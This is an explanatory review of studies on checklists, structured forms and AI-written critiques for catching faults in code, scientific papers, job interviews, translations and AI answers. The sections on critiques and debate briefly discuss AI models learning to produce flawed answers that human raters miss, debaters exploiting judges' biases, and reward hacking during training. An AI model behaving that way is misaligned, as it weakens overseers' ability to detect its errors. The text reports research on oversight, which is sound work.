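The instruction greatly increased the share of faults that reviewers caught, from 12% without instructions to 54% in the other three groups, or about four and a half times as many. The paper describes reviewers as eight times more likely to find a fault, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of percentages.

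Neither checklist produced a significant gain, even though the researchers had written the tailored one knowing exactly which faults were in the code. But with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of ten percentage points. Also, 357 of the 522 people who opened the experiment didn't finish it. If the checklists put off the less patient reviewers, the groups were no longer strictly comparable.

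The reviewers' explanations help show why the instruction worked and the checklists didn't. Several reviewers without instructions said they had been thinking about other things, such as readability. The instruction corrected this, which left less for a checklist to improve. Among those who missed the weak algorithm even with a checklist, the most common explanation was a lack of knowledge. One had considered MD5 and judged it a good choice, and a question about whether the encryption is strong enough won't help a reviewer who wrongly believes it is.

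Some people did benefit from the reminders. One had overlooked the data in the error message until a checklist item prompted a second look. Of the 76 people with a checklist, 32 found it helpful, but 10 of those said they could have found the faults without it.

A reviewer who looks only for security problems might miss an ordinary bug, much as the people who saw a shortened fault tree paid too little attention to the missing branches. The experiment can't show whether this happens, because the researchers had tried to remove every other kind of fault from the code.

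### Reviewing scientific papers

Scientific peer review is usually free-form. A journal sends a manuscript to two or three researchers, who write whatever comments they think useful and recommend whether to publish it. Medical journals also have detailed checklists of what a paper should report. One of these, CONSORT, is for randomised trials and includes items such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments and what harms they observed.

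Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, tested whether novices with a structured tool could spot missing information better than journals' usual reviewers. They recruited 119 early-career researchers who had never reviewed a randomised trial, gave them a short online course, and had each assess one manuscript. The tool, COBPeer, split eight CONSORT topics into specific details for the novice to mark as reported or not. It also asked whether the paper's main outcome matched the one registered in advance, since a switch can hide a disappointing result. Chauvin and colleagues compared the novices' answers with the problems that the journals' own reviewers had raised in their reports. They scored both groups against the judgments of pairs of experts in systematic reviews, which combine the results of many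 studies.

| | Novices with COBPeer | Usual reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Incompletely reported topics that they flagged | 86% | 20% |
| Adequately reported topics that they wrongly flagged | 39% | 23% |
| Switched outcomes that they caught | 61% | 11% |
| Unswitched outcomes that they wrongly flagged | 23% | 2% |

Overall, the novices classified 6.4 of the nine items correctly, compared with 5.0 for the usual reviewers. The novices raised many more false alarms, but they flagged incomplete items more than twice as often as complete ones. The usual reviewers were slightly more likely to flag a complete item than an incomplete one, so their comments didn't help an editor tell which items were incomplete.

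This is the clearest success for a checklist in this section, but the comparison favours the tool. The usual reviewers hadn't been asked to check these nine items and had the rest of the paper to consider, while the novices were trained and only had to check the items. The study also wasn't randomised, so it can't separate the effect of the tool from the effects of the training or the narrower task. It does show that a beginner who must answer specific questions can catch things that experienced reviewers normally leave unchecked.

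The tool's rule for combining answers probably caused some of the false alarms. If a novice marked even one detail as missing, the tool counted the whole topic as incomplete, whereas the experts counted only gaps that would seriously hinder a systematic review. Suppose a topic has four details and a novice wrongly marks each one as missing 10% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the tool will wrongly count the topic as incomplete 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% of the time. A longer list of details would raise this rate even if the novice were just as accurate on each one.

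Reminding reviewers of the items seems to achieve much less. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) describes two randomised trials with medical journals. In the intervention groups, the journal emailed reviewers ten important items that authors often report poorly and asked them to check each one. The researchers then measured how many of the ten were properly reported in the published article.

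| | Reminder | Usual practice | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 243 reports of trial results | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.7 points (−2.6 to 8.0) |
| 178 trial protocols (plans for trials) | 46.1% | 45.6% | 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3) |

The reminders had no clear effect, and the confidence intervals rule out a large one. One possible reason is that reviewers could ignore the email, whereas reviewers using COBPeer were expected to answer every question. But the two studies also measured different things. Speich and colleagues measured how complete the final articles were. Authors might leave out an item even after a reviewer points out that it's missing, so these trials don't show whether reviewers caught more omissions. For a journal that wants better papers, though, the final article matters more than how many omissions reviewers catch.

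Asking reviewers set questions can also make their reports cover more topics. In *Structured peer review*, Malički and Mehmani (2024) studied a pilot in which the publisher Elsevier asked reviewers nine questions, such as whether the methods were detailed enough to repeat the study. They analysed two reviews for each of 107 manuscripts from 23 journals. Although the questions were optional, 92% of reviewers answered all of them. About half of reviewers also pasted in what looked like a traditional report, and these reports covered a median of only four of the nine topics.

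The two reviewers of a manuscript made exactly the same recommendation 41% of the time, compared with 31% at the same journals before the pilot. The journals hadn't assigned manuscripts at random to the old and new formats, so something other than the format may explain the increase, and nobody checked whether the reviewers' answers were right. Reviewers at least partly agreed on the structure and flow of the writing in 72% of pairs, but on the statistics in only 52% and on whether the results supported the conclusions in only 53%. These last two questions are probably the most important for deciding whether to believe a paper, and they need the most judgment. A form can ensure that both reviewers address the statistics, but it doesn't give them the expertise to assess them.

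### Scoring job applicants

Employers can check the accuracy of job interviews by comparing interviewers' ratings with how well the people they hired later perform. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful and forms an overall impression. In a structured one, the interviewer asks every applicant the same job-related questions and scores the answers on a set scale, which often includes examples of good and poor answers.

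Researchers measure an interview's validity by how strongly its scores correlate with later job performance, usually as rated by supervisors. For many years, the standard figures came from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, who put validity at .51 for structured interviews and .38 for unstructured ones. Paul Sackett, Charlene Zhang and colleagues lowered these estimates to .42 and .19 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022). Observed correlations are too low because employers see only the performance of people they hire, but Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviews had corrected for this too strongly.

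The revision lowered the estimated accuracy of interviews in general but widened the estimated advantage of structured ones. If interview scores and job performance both follow bell curves, a structured interview will pick the better of two random applicants about 64% of the time, compared with 56% for an unstructured one. Structured interviews are still far from reliable, but the gain is useful to an employer who hires many people. However, supervisors' ratings are an imperfect measure of performance, because a supervisor may share some of the interviewer's biases.

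Structured interviews combine several interventions, and comparisons between studies give only a rough idea of which ones matter. Allen Huffcutt and Winfred Arthur, in *Hunter and Hunter (1984) Revisited* (1994), sorted interviews into four levels according to how far the employer had standardised the questions and the scoring. From the lowest level to the highest, validity was .20, .35, .56 and .57. These figures use the older corrections, so they are comparable with each other but not with the 2022 estimates. They suggest that set questions and formal scoring account for most of the benefit, and that banning follow-up questions adds almost nothing. Employers usually introduce set questions and formal scoring together, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. The content of the questions may also matter, because an interviewer who has to ask about the job has less time to chat about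 a shared hobby.

Much of the benefit of structure may come from reducing noise. In a 2004 paper, Schmidt and Ryan Zimmerman found that the average of three or four independent unstructured interviews predicted performance about as well as one structured interview. Adding people was an alternative to adding structure, as with Hatton's pairs of engineers. But three or four interviews cost an employer much more than one, so structure is probably cheaper here.

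### Choosing and wording the items

Checklists and rating forms seem to help most when their items point people to something they can check but would otherwise ignore. Peer reviewers following their usual process rarely compared a paper's main outcome with the trial register, and few developers thought about security until somebody mentioned it. General questions about a specification did little for people who were already looking for faults in it. However, this pattern comes from comparing quite different studies, and the failure of the tailored security checklist shows that relevant items don't always help.

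The wording of an item can also lead people to give the wrong answer or to answer a different question from the one intended. In the Elsevier pilot, "yes" was favorable on most questions, such as whether the authors had stated their objectives clearly. On three others, including whether the manuscript could benefit from language editing, "yes" meant something needed fixing. Malički and Mehmani later rewrote the questions so that the answers would all point in the same direction. They also recommended multiple-choice answers with space for an explanation.

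van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026), in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, looked for badly worded items by comparing experts' answers with those of five language models. Their checklist had 21 yes-or-no items about how well a paper reports a certain kind of statistical study, one that groups people by how they change over time. The researchers began with 38 papers on post-traumatic stress that experts had already assessed. On some items, the models and the experts almost always agreed, but on one they agreed only about 10% of the time.

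The researchers then revised the items that had caused the most trouble:

- One item asked whether the authors had reported the size of each group for all the statistical models they tested. The language models tended to say "yes" after finding the sizes for some of them, while the experts wanted all of them. The researchers split it into one item about the final model and another about all the models.
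- Another asked whether the paper included "information about the distribution of the observed variables". The language models accepted minimal descriptive statistics, but the experts expected more. The new version gave examples of the tests that would count.
- The researchers dropped four items altogether, including the one with 10% agreement, which asked for a plot for every model.

After the revision, agreement among the five models and the expert rose from 0.41 to 0.60 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was about as high on two new sets of papers, about school achievement and teenage delinquency. But some of the rise on the original papers was automatic, because removing the items that people and models disagree about most raises average agreement even if nobody judges the remaining items any better. The removed items may also have covered something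 important, such as whether the authors plotted every model.

Disagreement also doesn't prove that an item is ambiguous. "For all models tested" seems clear enough, and the language models may have stopped checking too soon. Splitting the item is still sensible, because a tired person could make the same mistake, but the study doesn't show that the new wording helps people. For the original papers, the researchers matched the experts' old answers to the new items instead of asking anyone to assess the papers again. A direct test would give some people the old wording and others the new, then compare both groups' answers with the facts in papers that somebody had already checked thoroughly.

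Better agreement on individual items may not make the total score more useful. On the original papers, the model that agreed best with the experts, GPT-5 mini, improved from 0.52 to 0.73 on a similar measure, Cohen's kappa. Yet the correlation between its ranking of the papers and the experts' ranking fell from 0.63 to 0.41. The other four models' rankings moved closer to the experts', so the drop may be peculiar to this model and these 38 papers. Still, anyone who uses a checklist to choose the best papers has reason to test the ranking as well as the answers.

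## Do AI-written critiques help people judge, and does their format matter?

Unlike a checklist, which lists kinds of fault to look for, a critique identifies a particular suspected fault. The reviewer then only has to decide whether that fault is real, which is often much easier than finding it. For example, a reviewer who would never notice that a program crashes on an empty file may be able to confirm the crash in a minute once somebody points it out.

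AI developers train models on people's judgments, which is why they are interested in critiques. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they prefer. If people regularly miss a kind of flaw, the model may learn to write answers that look good but contain it. Critiques are one remedy proposed in scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check unaided.

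A critique can also mislead, since a rater who accepts an invented fault as real may reject a good answer. Critiques therefore improve judgments only if they help raters confirm real faults without leading them to accept many false ones.

### OpenAI's first critique models

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to imitate human-written critiques of summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. In one example, the summary described the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the story was set in a video game.

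The researchers then asked paid evaluators to write as many criticisms of a summary as they could. Half worked alone, and the other half saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to spot. The writers of these summaries later judged which criticisms were valid and whether anyone had found the flaw.

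| Deliberately misleading summaries | With model critiques | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators who found the planted flaw | 45% | 27% |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 71% | 73% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.96 | 0.62 |

The evaluators found more real faults, and the share of false ones hardly changed. This is good evidence that critiques help people find flaws, at least in summaries of long passages that they may not have read in full. The researchers chose long passages to get a larger effect and told evaluators to read only as much as they needed. The evidence that critiques make overall judgments more accurate is weaker. On ordinary summaries written by the model, people found fault with 78% when they had critiques and 54% when they didn't. Their average rating was also lower with critiques, at 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6, but nobody checked whether the lower ratings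 were more accurate.

Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even though their own answers were harder to criticise. But the gap between how well models could detect a flawed answer and how well they could explain the flaw did not clearly shrink as the models grew, so a critique may leave out problems that the model could in some sense detect.

### A critic for code

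McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to computer code from ChatGPT. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 whose critiques consisted of quotations from the code, each followed by a comment on what was wrong with it. They trained it in four steps:

1. Contractors edited ChatGPT's code to insert subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They were asked to choose bugs that an existing AI critic missed in at least one of three attempts.
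2. The same contractors compared three AI critiques with their own description. They rated whether each one caught the inserted bug, missed anything serious, contained nitpicks or invented problems, and was good overall.
3. The researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict the overall ratings.
4. They used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

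Inserting bugs gave the researchers known errors to check critiques against. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but agreed much more often about whether a critique mentioned a known bug. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

The researchers also needed to control how many comments the critic made. A search procedure repeatedly forced the model to begin another quotation, kept the most promising continuations, and ended up with 28 candidate critiques. It then chose the one with the highest value of:

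reward model's score + bonus × number of quoted passages

A larger bonus favours longer critiques. Four settings gave averages of two to five quoted passages, and the standard setting gave four.

On naturally occurring bugs in ChatGPT's code, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time and to ChatGPT's own 62.7% of the time. The 63% in OpenAI's announcement refers to the comparison with ChatGPT. On inserted bugs, contractors preferred AI critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, and the AI critics caught far more of the bugs than the human reviewers. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and also because they sometimes lacked specialist knowledge.

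CriticGPT reported more nonexistent bugs and made more nitpicks than people did, though fewer than ChatGPT. When contractors edited CriticGPT's comments, the resulting critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer false or trivial comments, though still more than critiques by people working alone. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added new ones, so they probably helped mainly by filtering. Readers preferred the joint critiques to unaided human ones 60.4% of the time, slightly less often than they preferred CriticGPT's to the human ones, so it isn't clear that they valued the filtering.

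The researchers also ran the critic on answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater who could see the critique found a substantial fault in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of such answers to a similar degree. This comparison overstates how much the critiques help, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had already flagged. Flagging is still useful to an organisation deciding which answers to check again.

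These results all concern finding faults, but an experiment in the paper's appendix tested verdicts directly. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed. They had 20 minutes to say which was which and couldn't run the code. Critiques of both solutions did not significantly help them. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic itself couldn't find the bugs, because they had sampled many solutions to get a correct one but generated only one critique of each. They also used an early critic without the search procedure. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a stronger critic would have improved the verdicts.

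### Catching more and inventing more

McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug and also more likely to contain invented ones. This is a trade-off between recall and precision:

recall = real faults found / all real faults

precision = real faults found / all comments made

Suppose a program has five bugs, and a rater needs five minutes to check each comment. The critic can write a short critique or a long one.

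| | Short critique | Long critique |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 4 | 12 |
| Comments that identify a real bug | 3 | 4 |
| Precision | 75% | 33% |
| Recall | 60% | 80% |
| Time to check every comment | 20 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Invented bugs accepted, if the rater believes one false comment in five | 0.2 | 1.6 |

With the long critique, the rater finds one more real bug but spends 40 more minutes and accepts 1.4 more invented bugs on average. A rater with only half an hour would find more real bugs with the short critique, which would reveal all three of its bugs in that time. The rater could check only six of the long critique's 12 comments, and would find two real bugs on average if they chose those six at random.

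Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later OpenAI system that reviews proposed code changes. They deliberately gave up some recall for precision, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. They give a formula for the value of a comment:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

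Suppose catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes five, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment is then worth showing if it has more than a 21% chance of being right. Only one of the eight comments that the long critique adds to the short one identifies a real bug (12.5%), so adding them wastes more time than it saves, even though a third of the long critique's comments are right overall. If catching a bug saved ten hours instead, the threshold would fall to about 2.5% and the extra comments would be worth checking. The best length for a critique therefore depends on how serious the faults are, so a critic can't be tuned once for every use.

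Trębacz and colleagues advise against using the same reviewer for training a model and for helping people. They note that oversensitivity is acceptable in an automated check used for training, because no person has to read its false alarms.

A better critic can improve both recall and precision. Access to the whole codebase and the ability to run code helped the OpenAI reviewer catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. Programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This rate roughly indicates usefulness but doesn't measure precision, because people may follow bad advice or ignore good advice. The researchers also warn that teams may rely on the reviewer too much and treat a review with no comments as proof that the code is safe.

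### Which properties of a critique matter

A critic can reach the right verdict about an answer but explain it poorly, so *RealCritic* (2025) counts a critique as good if it leads to a correct revision. This test makes sense for critiques meant to improve answers, but a rater who only has to accept or reject an answer may not need a correction.

In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar test when collecting critiques of video captions. A model drafted a caption, a trained expert wrote what was wrong with it, and the model revised it. If the new caption still had errors, the expert had to rewrite the critique.

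The researchers then made flawed versions of these critiques, each with one kind of flaw, and trained a video model on each version. An original critique might say "the man is wearing black, not white". The inaccurate version would change black to blue, and the unconstructive version would say only that the man isn't wearing white. The incomplete version would leave out a needed correction.

| Critiques used in training | Caption score | Picks the better caption | Critique score |
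|---|---|---|---|
| Original, checked by a second person | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Human, before the second check | 14.8 | 73.1% | 35.7 |
| Unconstructive | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| Incomplete | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| Inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro after watching the video | 12.7 | 62.0% | 26.2 |

The first and last columns measure how closely the model's captions and critiques matched the wording of human-approved ones. The middle column shows how often the model rated a corrected caption above the faulty draft; guessing would give 50%.

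All three kinds of damage to the critiques made results worse, and inaccuracy had the largest effect. A model trained only on corrected captions, without critiques or preference labels, had a caption score of 12.0 and picked the better caption 50.9% of the time, so inaccurate critiques seem to have been about as useful as none. However, the three kinds of damage may not have been equally severe, so their ranking is less certain than the finding that each property matters.

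The experiment also measured how well a model learned, not how well people judged, and the order could easily differ for people. Someone watching the video can see that the man isn't wearing white and doesn't need to be told the right colour. A false comment may also do less harm to a person who checks it than to a model that learns from it.

### Templates for critiques

A test of format alone would give raters the same criticisms in different formats, such as continuous prose, a numbered list or text under fixed headings, and compare the accuracy of their verdicts. The experiments on CriticGPT and video captions didn't do this. CriticGPT always attached its comments to quotations, and Cen and colleagues changed what the critiques said.

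*Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested a template for AI-written rubrics, which an AI grader then used to evaluate software repairs. The template asked for the root cause of the bug, the requirements for a repair, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable solutions. Without it, the grader's agreement score (Cohen's kappa) fell from 0.38 to 0.29. The template probably helped because it made the model work out the cause of the bug, so headings that don't prompt such analysis might not help. The evidence is also indirect, because the study tested a template for rubrics rather than critiques.

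Templates can also encourage padding. *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (2026) describes peer reviews with about 40 numbered weaknesses and 40 numbered questions, most of them routine requests such as reporting standard deviations. Each item looks specific, but together they are little help in judging whether the paper is sound. Such reviews are rare. Only nine reviews from a large AI conference had 30 or more numbered items in this style. Very short reviews had problems too. Under the paper's rubric, 34% of the shortest tenth counted as relying on quick impressions, compared with 24% of the rest.

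A format's instructions may matter more than its appearance. A critic that must always produce a criticism will criticise even perfect answers. Saunders and colleagues' models worked this way, so the researchers used separate scores to decide whether an answer needed a critique and whether a critique was helpful. A template with a compulsory "weaknesses" section creates the same problem unless the critic can leave it empty.

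### Debate as a pair of opposed critiques

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI safety via debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers and criticise each other's cases in front of a judge, who decides between them. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI adviser argues for an answer that may be right or wrong.

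*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier experiments. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer questions about a text when they lacked full access to it. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found in a similar setting that debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. But Kenton and colleagues found the same year that when debaters had no extra information, debate wasn't consistently better than letting the judge answer directly. A 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues suggests that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling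 right answers from wrong ones.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19. Reading a debate raised their accuracy on factual claims by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. AI judges given human demographic profiles and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human participants.

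In their own study, Carro and colleagues had 507 people judge debates on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Participants chose a statement before and after reading the debate. The researchers also tested AI judges, most of which had far more prior knowledge of the topics than the participants.

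| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | .068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

People's accuracy rose by 16 percentage points, to 57.6%, after they read a debate, while the accuracy of those who had a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. This is weaker evidence for debate than it looks, because the debate group happened to start below chance, and switching answers at random would tend to bring its accuracy back towards 50%. Judging by the percentages, the group had 92 people, and for a group that size a score of 57.6% is compatible with guessing. Two other groups also read debates before taking part in discussions. Their accuracy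 rose by 11 and 4 points, but neither rise was significant after correction for multiple tests. Overall, debate probably helped a little.

Debate may have helped only because it gives the judge arguments for both answers, whereas a consultant argues for only one. Carro and colleagues didn't test a neutral adviser who set out the best case for each side, so they can't show that having two opponents is better than having both sets of arguments.

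Combining people's judgments after a debate improved accuracy only slightly. A group vote weighted by confidence was right 65.3% of the time, compared with 61.3% for individual judges. The same kind of vote was right 45.8% of the time before the debate, so most of the improvement came from the debate. Discussing the question after reading the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

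Debate can harm a judge that already knows the answer, because the judge gains nothing from hearing that answer defended but may believe a clever argument for the wrong one. The accuracy of one AI judge, the small model Gemma 3 4B, dropped to about chance. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) raises a related worry about judges' biases. If training rewards debaters for winning, they may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

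Recent work has also used debate to produce rewards for training other models, rather than to inform people. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) has a critic argue about a proposed answer before a weaker AI judge scores it. The paper also cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system being overseen. Success rates in all four games fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

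In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, another criticises it, and the first replies before a judge decides. This reduced reward hacking (getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the grading) compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. Carro and colleagues describe a less encouraging 2026 study, in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

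### AI feedback in peer review

Scientific peer review offers much larger tests of AI critiques, but accuracy is hard to measure there. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, examine ten criteria that reviewers use and conclude that only one, the completeness of reporting, has fairly reliable ground truth when a decision is due. Reviewers can partly check others, such as technical correctness, but nobody can know at that point how important a paper will be. This probably helps explain why the clearest success for a checklist in peer review, the COBPeer tool, concerned missing information.

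*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment at ICLR 2025, a large AI conference. An AI system read each selected review and sent the reviewer private comments on vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. For example, when a reviewer asked how a method performed on the Llama model, the system pointed to results for Llama 2 in the paper, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3. Reviewers could ignore the feedback, and the system didn't suggest new criticisms. The system resembles the software that IARPA's REASON programme is meant to produce for intelligence analysts.

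Of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, reviewers updated 26.6%, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Being selected for feedback made reviews about 14 words longer on average, and authors' replies 6% longer. Two AI researchers, who didn't know which version was which, preferred the updated review in 89 of 100 cases. But Thakkar and colleagues drew these 100 from reviews in which the reviewer had adopted most of the feedback, so the figure doesn't describe reviews in general. Overall, reviewers adopted fewer than one in five suggestions.

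The experiment shows that AI feedback can make reviews more specific, but it didn't measure whether the criticisms were right. The feedback had little chance of correcting mistakes, because the system commented on a misunderstanding only when it was certain and could quote the passage that proved it. Nearly all of its comments were therefore requests for more detail. The feedback didn't significantly change reviewers' average scores or the acceptance rate (32.3% with feedback and 30.8% without).

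The AAAI-26 conference gave every paper in full review an AI-written review in addition to the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day. It examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages. It then drafted a review with fixed sections, criticised the draft and revised it. The reviews gave no scores or recommendations.

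In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, the AI reviews scored 0.67 higher for identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising new points. They scored 0.38 worse for dwelling on minor issues and 0.22 worse for making technical errors of their own. In written comments, respondents complained about the AI reviews' length and poor grasp of what made a paper important. The survey was voluntary, and respondents knew which review came from an AI, so these ratings may partly reflect their attitudes to AI. Only 13.8% of the committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper.

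To test accuracy more directly, the researchers planted 783 errors in published papers and compared the staged system with a single review prompt.

| Type of planted error | Single prompt | Staged system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 42.9% | 63.9% |

Here, a prescribed order of work clearly helped a critic find more faults. But the staged system also had more computation and could run code and search the web, so the order doesn't explain the whole improvement. Compiling the final review also lost some findings. Of the significance errors, the stage devoted to them caught 53%, but only 45% appeared in the finished review. The test measured only recall, so it can't show how many false criticisms came with the extra discoveries.

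Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, measured both kinds of mistake. Their system, EquiReview-R, starts with an existing AI review and turns each criticism into a structured record of the alleged failure, where it occurs, the strongest evidence for and against it, and what would settle the matter. The system then keeps, narrows, merges or removes each criticism, and only afterwards looks for problems the review missed.

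Suppose a review claims that the researchers used test data to choose their model. The system must check how they chose it and whether they looked at the test results. It may then keep the claim, drop it, or reduce it to a complaint about unclear reporting.

Zhang and colleagues compared EquiReview-R with the original reviewing system on 271 papers. They also compared it with a version of the original system that used about as much computation as EquiReview-R, but to generate more criticism.

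| | Original system | Same system, more computation | EquiReview-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticisms per paper | 17.6 | 21.9 | 12.9 |
| Papers with a major omission | 14.4% | 13.7% | 12.5% |
| Papers with a major unjustified criticism | 15.5% | 17.3% | 8.1% |

More computation alone produced longer reviews with slightly more unjustified criticism. Using the extra computation to check existing criticisms roughly halved the unjustified ones without causing more omissions. Without this checking step, the share of papers with a major unjustified criticism rose to 14.2%, so the step seems to explain most of the benefit. A second test used pairs of papers, one with an inserted problem and one without. EquiReview-R found 95.8% of the problems and raised a false concern about 3.3% of the clean papers. The version that only generated more criticism found 96.7% of the problems but raised false concerns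 about 10.8% of the clean papers.

This is the best evidence here that structure can improve a critique's accuracy. The structure that helped was a requirement to look for evidence against each criticism before including it, not a set of headings for the finished review. However, AI models decided which criticisms were justified, and Zhang and colleagues don't treat those decisions as objective truth. If the judging models shared a misunderstanding with the reviewing system, the test wouldn't detect it. The researchers also didn't give the reviews to human editors, so the study can't show whether shorter, better-supported critiques would improve their decisions.

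## Does attaching each comment to an exact passage help?

OpenAI's code critic attached every comment to a quotation, but its developers didn't test whether the quotations made the comments more useful. Machine translation offers better evidence. Since 2006, people have judged the entries in WMT, an annual competition for translation systems, and researchers have compared several judging formats on the same texts.

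Marking an exact passage, or span, requires more decisions than giving a score. The rater has to decide whether there is an error, where it starts and ends, and often what kind it is and how serious. As *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes, raters choose these boundaries themselves, so two people can spot the same mistake and still highlight different words.

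### Three ways to score a translation

Suppose a German sentence means "The clinic will be closed on Tuesday, the director said, so patients should call the emergency number." A system translates it as "The clinic will be closed at Thursday, so patients should call the emergency number." The translation gives the wrong day, uses "at" instead of "on", and omits "the director said".

- **A single score.** The rater compares the two texts and picks a number from 0 to 100. Labels along the scale help, such as 66 for a translation that keeps most of the meaning. A rater might give this one 60.
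- **Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM).** The rater highlights each error, chooses its type from a list, and grades it as major or minor. Here, "Thursday" is a major mistranslation, "at" is a minor grammatical error, and the missing director might be a minor omission. A formula then produces the score.
- **Error Span Annotation (ESA).** The rater highlights the same errors and grades them as major or minor, but doesn't classify them. The rater then gives an overall score from 0 to 100 with the marks still in view, perhaps 45 because the wrong day could send patients to a closed clinic.

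Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, set the weights that researchers usually use for MQM:

penalty = 5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors

The example gets 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 points, where 0 is perfect. Minor punctuation errors count for only 0.1, and a segment too garbled to analyse gets 25, the maximum. (A segment is usually a sentence or a paragraph.)

The formula depends on judgments about which raters may reasonably disagree. If a rater calls the omission major, the penalty rises from 7 to 11. The penalty also grows with length, so a segment with two equally bad sentences gets 14 points although the translation is no worse on average. ESA avoids both problems by letting the rater choose the final score, but it loses the consistency of a fixed rule.

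### Comparing the formats

Freitag and colleagues had professional translators apply MQM to ten sets of translations in each of two language pairs. Other professionals gave the same translations a single score from 0 to 6, as did crowd workers. These are some of the resulting ranks for Chinese to English:

| Source of translation | Crowd, single score | Professionals, single score | Professionals, MQM |
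|---|---|---|---|
| Human translator A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human translator B | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| THUNLP | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Online-B | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The professionals' single scores put all ten in the same order as MQM, apart from one tie. For English to German, the only difference was that two neighbours swapped places. The crowd workers used the same simple scale as the professionals but produced a very different ranking, so the raters' expertise mattered much more here than whether they marked errors.

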